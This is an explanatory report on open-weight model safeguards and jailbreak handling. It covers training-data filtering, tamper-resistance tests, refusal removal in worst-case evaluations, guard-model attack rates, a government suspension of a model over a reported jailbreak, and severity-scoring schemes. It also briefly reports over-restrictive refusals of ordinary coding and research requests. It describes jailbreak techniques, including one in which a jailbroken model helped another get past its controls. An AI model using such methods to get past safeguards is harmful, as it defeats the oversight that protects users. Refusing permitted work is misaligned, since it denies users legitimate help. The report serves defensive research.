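### What defenders learn from open weights

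Open weights also help the people who build safeguards. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, for example, the organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, and gave the full data to the British and American government testers. The organisers also published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model, so outside researchers could study working attacks with little risk to commercial services.

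Developers of closed models can use this data to train and test their own safeguards, though Dziemian and colleagues don't report whether any has done so. The data may be of limited use to the best-defended companies, because attacks on Qwen rarely worked on their models.

Outside researchers usually need open weights to develop and check guards that use a model's internal activity to detect jailbreaks before it answers, though closed developers can build them for their own models. Xu and colleagues tested one such guard on Llama and Mistral. On both models, it stopped at least 96% of previously successful attacks for 11 of the 13 kinds of jailbreak. It stopped fewer than half of the attacks for the other two kinds, one that unfolds over several messages and one that uses different languages.

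*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explores using transfer as a defence. A service could send each prompt to a small model first and look for signs of a jailbreak before the main model sees it. Attacks on strong models tend to work on weaker ones, which should help such a system. In one example, a jailbreak written for a Llama model with 70 billion weights also worked on a model with only 125 million. But a very small model may not understand an elaborately disguised request, and a prompt that fails on it for that reason could still jailbreak the larger model.

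## What can a developer do before releasing weights it cannot recall?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and test what an attacker could turn it into. The developer can also release the model in stages or publish a separate filter with it. Leaving dangerous material out has the best experimental support, at least in biology, but no method yet stops a capable attacker who has the weights. A developer should therefore judge a release by what the model could do once its refusals are removed.

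### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Getting past a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model can provide useful information. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to find that material and supply it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that another language model had compiled. A small classifier then read the documents with two or more of these terms and decided which to remove. More than 90% of documents didn't need this second check, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.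 The strictest version removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on questions about dual-use biology with the answer choices hidden. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of retraining on the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps.

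Ten thousand steps of retraining is less protection than it sounds, because it took only about 17 hours on two GPUs and would cost around $70 at the price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think finding good training material may be harder. The research datasets and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. As a precaution, they did not publish the text their filter removed.

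Filtering also leaves a gap, because an attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt without retraining the model. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, closed this gap. But even harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking used alone, and every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

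Someone who already has the right paper could read it themselves, so this gap may not help an attacker much. The risk would be greater if a filtered model could also find the right papers and combine them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large ones.

Data filtering is better suited to harms that require detailed scientific facts, because those facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. It is less suited to preventing abusive output or compliance with harmful requests, which require no specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case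 Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model had about as much biology knowledge as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because so much of the knowledge is dual-use. A model can also acquire cybersecurity skills after its main training. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from later training. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented that improvement. To prevent it, Z.ai would have had to leave out some of the practice tasks that rewarded the model for finding and exploiting flaws.

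### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. One approach is to simulate attacks during safety training and adjust the weights so that each attack achieves less.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions, built *TamperBench*, a common test for such methods. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, one attack on a Qwen model cut its score from 59% to 18%, and a model that badly damaged might agree to everything but still be useless to a criminal.

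An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The unhardened Llama model reached 0.88. A version hardened with a method called TAR scored 0.12 lower, but its general knowledge score before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original, a loss few developers would accept.

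The researchers also applied seven hardening methods to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The weak attack is more like a business fine-tuning a model on slightly contaminated data than a criminal tampering with it. Hardening may therefore be worth doing to prevent accidents, even if it doesn't stop deliberate tampering.

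The University of Waterloo press release *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the 21 models tested sound stronger than they were. They had at most about eight billion weights each, far fewer than the leading open-weight models of 2026. Still, quicker tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer. TamperBench also tested only refusals, so its results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models lacked the knowledge in the first place.

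Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between reported and independently tested resistance. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best result in outside tests was several hundred fine-tuning steps. The paper lists 16 open problems, including whether any achievable amount of resistance would be a real barrier, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also suggests building resistance in during the main training instead of adding it at the end.

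Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested that idea, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model to the level of one trained on unfiltered data.

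| Protection, on a model with about one billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Undoing suppression took three times as much retraining as undoing document filtering for the smallest model and 20 times as much for the largest. That trend is encouraging, but two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over the token-filtered one also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

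Filtering training data token by token could be a cheaper improvement. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this works better than removing whole documents and becomes more effective as models grow. They warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few passages a filter misses. They also warn that filtering shouldn't be a developer's only safeguard.

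Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 300 million. The results probably differ partly because the two studies defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which a model can get better at partly by picking up the style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions. The studies also used different models and subject matter. A claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens means little without a description of how recovery was tested.

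### Testing the worst case

If an attacker can remove any safeguard, a developer can do the same first and measure what the model is then capable of. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

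They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. To maximise its biology skills, they trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory protocols, among other tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The retrained model did no better than o3 on any cybersecurity test, and neither could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

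OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss was usually the best open-weight model at biology, but often by only a small margin. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

That decision rested on the arguments that even a retrained gpt-oss would fall short of the dangerous level (absolute risk) and that attackers could already download a model nearly as capable (marginal risk).

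Wallace and colleagues' argument about marginal risk was cautious in one respect, because they retrained only their own model and so probably overstated its lead over its rivals. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, ten releases that each add a seemingly harmless three points could together add 30. They recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

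The absolute argument weakens with time, because a model's weights stay the same while people find better ways to use them. Wallace and colleagues gave the model fairly simple tools, had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to train it on, and did not try to teach it the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Their cyber training barely improved the model, which they think is partly because it had already received extensive general training.

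GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on that explanation. GLM-5.2 had also been trained extensively, but two months later Z.ai had raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% without changing the base model. Z.ai used far more practice tasks and a very long training run, so few criminals could repeat the work. But another company could, and criminals could download the resulting model if that company published it. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 on a smaller budget might have missed most of this potential.

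The comparison with other open-weight models, by contrast, has become more favorable to OpenAI. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. An attacker looking for the most capable open-weight model would no longer choose gpt-oss. OpenAI's decision to release the weights therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, partly because other companies took bigger risks.

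A developer can't withdraw the weights when a test goes out of date, so it should leave a margin for improvements in tools. If a retrained model scores ten points below a dangerous level and better tools add five points a year, the margin lasts two years. Nobody can forecast that rate precisely, but a model that only just passes is a poor candidate for permanent release.

Few developers publish tests of how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned safety-related data curation, none mentioned training against tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation included tampering tests. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

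### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service or to selected partners, and publishes the weights later. The delay gives the developer time to find problems while it can still change its plans, and gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can run it without supervision.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and gave subscribers to its coding service immediate access, but did not release the weights until August 28. It planned to use the two weeks in between to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners and to harden the model. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), the aim was to limit the model's ability to attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

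Z.ai was fairly open about the danger. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai wrote in its documentation that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. This requirement could influence a few large cloud companies, but it won't affect criminals. It also doesn't cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released a day earlier under a standard licence.

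Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the full model's weights came out, gives scores of 84.5% for finding flaws and 54.4% for exploiting them, and the documentation released with the weights gives the same figures. Either the hardening left these abilities unchanged or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests, and the scores don't show which. Anthropic later removed the model's refusals and built working exploits with it, which suggests that much of the attack ability remained.

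A delay can be worth its cost even if it usually finds nothing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous enough to cause harm *H*, and the delay has a probability *d* of revealing the danger and stopping the release. Ignoring any benefit to defenders, the delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > cost of the delay

If the developer will release the weights whatever its evaluation finds, *d* is zero. Z.ai promised a release date before finishing its evaluation, which made stopping harder, although it could still have postponed again. A developer can make a delay more meaningful by stating in advance which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

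Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between open and closed release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. Encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with the developer's cooperation currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading language model has. These arrangements could serve as intermediate stages, but they give up much of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

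### Publishing a guard model

A developer can also publish a guard model, a safety classifier that users can run alongside the main model. Mistral's Shieldstral checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does a similar job for text and comes in two sizes.

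Cisco attacked both sizes, along with the ordinary gpt-oss models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18% | 92% |

The guard models did worse than the ordinary ones, but Cisco tested them as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. The results show that nobody should use gpt-oss-safeguard as a safer replacement for gpt-oss, but not how well it works as a filter. To measure that, a tester would have to place it in front of another model and count the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Cisco's rates also vary between studies. In its 2025 tests, multi-turn attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 40% of the time, half the rate in this study.

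Guard models can be very useful to a hospital, school or hosting company that wants to protect its users, as DeepSeek's test of R1 with its risk controls suggests. But an attacker won't install one. Publishing a guard model is good practice, but it shouldn't count as a reason to consider a dangerous model safe to release.

### Release, hold back or offer hosted access

A developer can then publish the weights, keep the model to itself and a few trusted partners, or sell access through its own service. Selling access lets the developer keep its system-level safeguards, but users give up the advantages of having their own copy.

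Restricting open-weight models also affects defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Cornelißen describes a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own code. A self-hosted model avoids that problem, though a vetted-access programme could solve it without giving the same ability to everyone.

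Developers can't rely on a model's size to keep malicious users from getting and using it. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights and takes up roughly 1,500 gigabytes in its original form. Within a day of the release, a compressed version of 467 gigabytes was available, just small enough to fit on a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000.

A general ranking of models isn't a good basis for the decision either. GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 tied on a broad index of intelligence, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. When the American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20. The case for releasing Kimi K3's weights was therefore much stronger than the case for releasing GLM-5.3's, at least on cybersecurity.

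A developer has a good case for publishing weights if the model still falls well short of enabling serious harm after testers have made a determined effort to retrain it. If it doesn't fall well short, or the developer hasn't run this test, hosted access is the better choice because the developer can still publish the weights later. A competitor may release a similar model in the meantime, which reduces the benefit of waiting, but the delay still gives defenders more time to fix the flaws that such models can find.

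## How should a developer respond to a reported jailbreak?

A developer that receives a jailbreak report should reproduce the jailbreak, then work out what it gives attackers that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The answer should determine how urgently the developer restricts access and builds a fix. Afterward, the developer has to check that the fix works and tell the people affected. In June 2026, Anthropic had to do much of this with its newest model offline, because the US government acted before the two had agreed how serious the jailbreak was.

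### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and intervened three days after the model's release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to approved organisations |
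| June 12 | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the export-control order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it shut the models off for everyone. A developer that can tell groups of users apart has more choices in an emergency, such as keeping a model running for verified customers while it investigates.

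It is still unclear exactly how Amazon's report reached the government. Anthropic says only that officials "became aware" of it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard within days of the model's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". That may mean Amazon, but it doesn't show who passed the report on or whether Anthropic had received it first.

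### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that evening, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed it had identified the report behind the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

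The government objected to Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

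These accounts are largely compatible. The jailbreak could have been narrow, as Anthropic said, even if the company had declined to act on it, as officials said. The two sides disagreed about what a developer should do while the severity of a jailbreak is in dispute. Anthropic wanted to keep the model available until someone showed that it was dangerous, while officials wanted it offline until someone showed that it was safe.

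Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5 did. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this code from attackers. But Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it ran the comparison. Finding a flaw in a large codebase is much harder than recognising it after someone has pointed to the right file, so it matters how much help the weaker models received.

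A developer also needs to know what else the technique could do. Security researchers often demonstrate a method on known flaws because they can check the results without endangering anyone, but such a demonstration can't show whether the method would uncover unknown flaws. Anthropic was right to consider whether the technique exposed the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It says the technique exposed none of them, but it describes no tests beyond the flaws in Amazon's report.

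Anthropic's first statement also didn't mention the exploit code. The company acknowledged the code on June 30 and called the whole episode a borderline case. Its published categories include exploit development among the high-risk requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards seem to have failed in that one instance, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

### Why "no jailbreaks" is the wrong standard

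Anthropic argued that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new model releases. Outside experts broadly agree that no developer can promise a model without jailbreaks. CNAS explains that a safeguard learns an approximate boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so it will always misclassify some requests.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, makes the same argument from experience with ordinary software, where companies long ago accepted that they would never remove every flaw. It also cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

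A proof that some successful prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find or how much damage it could do. Vassilev's result applies equally to Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, but FAR.AI spent $58 per universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 on Fable 5 without finding one. A government that suspends every model with a known jailbreak would treat the two models alike.

Officials wanted Anthropic to fix one jailbreak and take the model down in the meantime. That is more reasonable than demanding that it eliminate all jailbreaks, which they did not publicly do. They also had grounds for concern beyond Amazon's report. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal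 jailbreak, so the institute's method presumably worked on a limited range of requests.

Politics made the order harder to interpret. The administration was already fighting with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps promoting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. He has a point, since Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and officials were bound to worry about a way around the barrier between Mythos and the public.

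### What the fix achieved

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of them the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the service blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

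Anthropic found that several models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker who triggers the new classifier and is rerouted to Opus 4.8 may therefore still get what Amazon's researchers got, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it. This isn't necessarily a defect, because rerouting is meant to keep users away from abilities that only the stronger model has, and Anthropic says this technique didn't give access to any of those.

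But that account also implies that the fix prevented very little harm. Meanwhile, the new classifier interrupts more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more. Users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The Resilient Cyber article reports that Fable 5 passed even its author's request for recent research on jailbreaks to Opus 4.8.

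The fix may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, or if it blocked a technique that someone could have developed into something worse. A developer should be honest about which of these reasons it has, because it can consider removing a fix that mainly reassures officials once they are reassured.

The 99% figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop an attacker who keeps trying or changes the technique. Anthropic could notice a long run of blocked requests, but a reworded attack that is new to the classifier is harder to guard against. Anthropic hasn't said how well the classifier handles close variants. CNAS recommends testing variants as part of reproducing any reported jailbreak.

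Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI. It would be useful for CAISI to publish its own results, especially since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

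Later tests by others are reassuring about Fable 5 in general. FAR.AI's results, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* four weeks after the model's return, included no universal jailbreak of it. But FAR.AI was looking for techniques that work across many dangerous requests, so its test doesn't confirm that Anthropic fixed the narrow jailbreak that Amazon found.

A developer should keep every reported jailbreak, even after fixing it, and run it again on each new version of the model. A newer version can be easier to jailbreak, as Fable 5.1 seemed to be in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Software companies routinely retest in this way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault.

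### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the June dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4).

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

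| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does the technique work? | One vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
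| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns knowledge of how to manipulate language models. A jailbreak might be easy for anyone to use but produce only what a beginner could find in a tutorial. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those three.

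The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level, then can raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it, such as that the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor skips these steps and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

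*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scale that rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that gives help with an attack common tutorials already explain rates CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes more sense than it might seem. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which makes the scale roughly logarithmic. Suppose that the danger of a jailbreak depends on the product of four quantities, one for each axis:

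danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

If each point on an axis tripled the danger, a jailbreak that scored two points higher would be nine times as dangerous. A capability gain of zero ends the assessment because it makes the product zero, whatever the other factors are.

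Adding the scores from each axis gives a point for being easy to find the same weight as a point for helping an expert, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have calibrated the axes that precisely. A broad, public jailbreak with a small capability gain could therefore outscore a secret one that gives experts serious help with a single kind of attack. The assessor can partly correct this by raising the level, but that relies on the judgement that a scoring system is supposed to make more consistent.

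### How Log4Shell goes from serious to zero

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have given the attacker a large capability gain, because they would have learned a way into an enormous number of systems that nobody knew to protect.

If the technique works only on that one flaw, it scores zero for breadth. It could also score low on the last two axes if it takes skill to use and few people know about it. The total might then understate the danger, so an assessor can raise the level when a single output is severe enough. Anthropic describes such an output as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software, which fits Log4Shell well.

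Every scanner now detects the flaw, so an assessor today would stop at the first axis and rate the same jailbreak CJS-0. Amazon's jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could match everything in the report. With that rating, the government would have had a number to dispute instead of the word "narrow". It might still have disagreed, but it would have had to say what Fable 5 did that existing tools couldn't, or what else the technique could unlock.

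A rating based on one output can also miss what else a technique could do. A jailbreak demonstrated only on Log4Shell might also get the model to find a flaw that no scanner detects. Before rating the jailbreak zero, the developer should try it on harder tasks, including some that weaker models have failed.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The first axis compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, anyone with suitable hardware could use it to write exploits. A Fable 5 jailbreak that produced exploits of the same quality would have offered a substantial gain in July but a much smaller one in September.

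This approach is reasonable for deciding which of ten reports to investigate first, but it works less well for judging whether the industry's models are becoming more dangerous. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

The baseline is also ambiguous when one technique works on many models. Suppose a new jailbreak makes five companies' models write the same dangerous exploit, which all five normally refuse to write. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, all five could conclude that the capability gain is zero. The draft should state that the baseline excludes abilities that attackers can get only through the jailbreak being assessed.

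Greater discoverability raises the score, because a secret jailbreak becomes more severe once someone publishes it. A rating should therefore carry a date and list the tools the assessor used for comparison, and the developer should repeat the assessment when the jailbreak's discoverability or the available tools change. Without that information, readers can't tell whether CJS-1 ratings from July and December mean the same thing.

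### Who should do the scoring

The developer has the best access to its own model and logs, but it also has the most to lose from a high score. It chooses the baseline, runs the comparison and decides how long the fix can wait. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several leading developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute the severity, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

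Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, but only "upon confirmation of severity". It has set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait for someone to read a report. A deadline for assessing severity would also help.

Resilient Cyber compares AI developers owning a scale to software companies running their own vulnerability scoring, and favors giving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges being biased.

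CNAS wants the government to have its own process. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate them before officials chose a response. This would have helped a lot in June, when Anthropic had to guess which report had led to the order. But a government that is already fighting with a company isn't a neutral judge either, so both sides should score the jailbreak and explain where they differ.

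CNAS and 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, have proposed different criteria. The three systems overlap, but each includes something that another leaves out.

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Yes, compared with existing tools | Yes | Yes |
| Range of requests | Yes, within cybersecurity | Yes, across all domains | Yes |
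| Whether it works in long agent tasks | No separate score | Yes | No separate score |
| Effort needed to use it | Yes | No separate score | No separate score |
| How easily others can obtain it | Yes | Yes | No separate score |
| Number of companies and models affected | No separate score | No separate score | Yes |

The last row can make a large difference. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

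score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger)

If flexibility and danger are both rated 0.5, a jailbreak that works on every model from all five companies tested scores 7.0, and one that works on only one of ten models from those companies scores 3.65. This difference is useful for deciding whether to warn the whole industry, but much less useful for deciding whether to take one model offline, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model.

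None of these criteria accounts for what a particular model has access to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, has had the same problem for years. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that gives more weight to a flaw's circumstances. Businesses that build on Claude will also need to assess jailbreaks themselves, since Anthropic can't know everything they have connected it to.

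The Frontier Model Forum has since taken up the idea, proposing its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks in November 2026, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that it already runs a system for sharing information among developers. A common scale would make those exchanges easier, but the members would still have a conflict of interest because they would be rating jailbreaks of their own products.

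### Pliny's disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak announced in public is much harder to judge than Amazon's finding, which at least went through weeks of testing. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, for example, claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards with a mixture of disguised text and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber, which calls the jailbreak "alleged". Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it.

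The output reportedly included exploit code, and a jailbroken Opus model helped Pliny get around Fable 5's controls. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits* reports Pliny's argument that the safeguards create a false sense of security and frustrate researchers who need offensive techniques for defensive work. Anthropic had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

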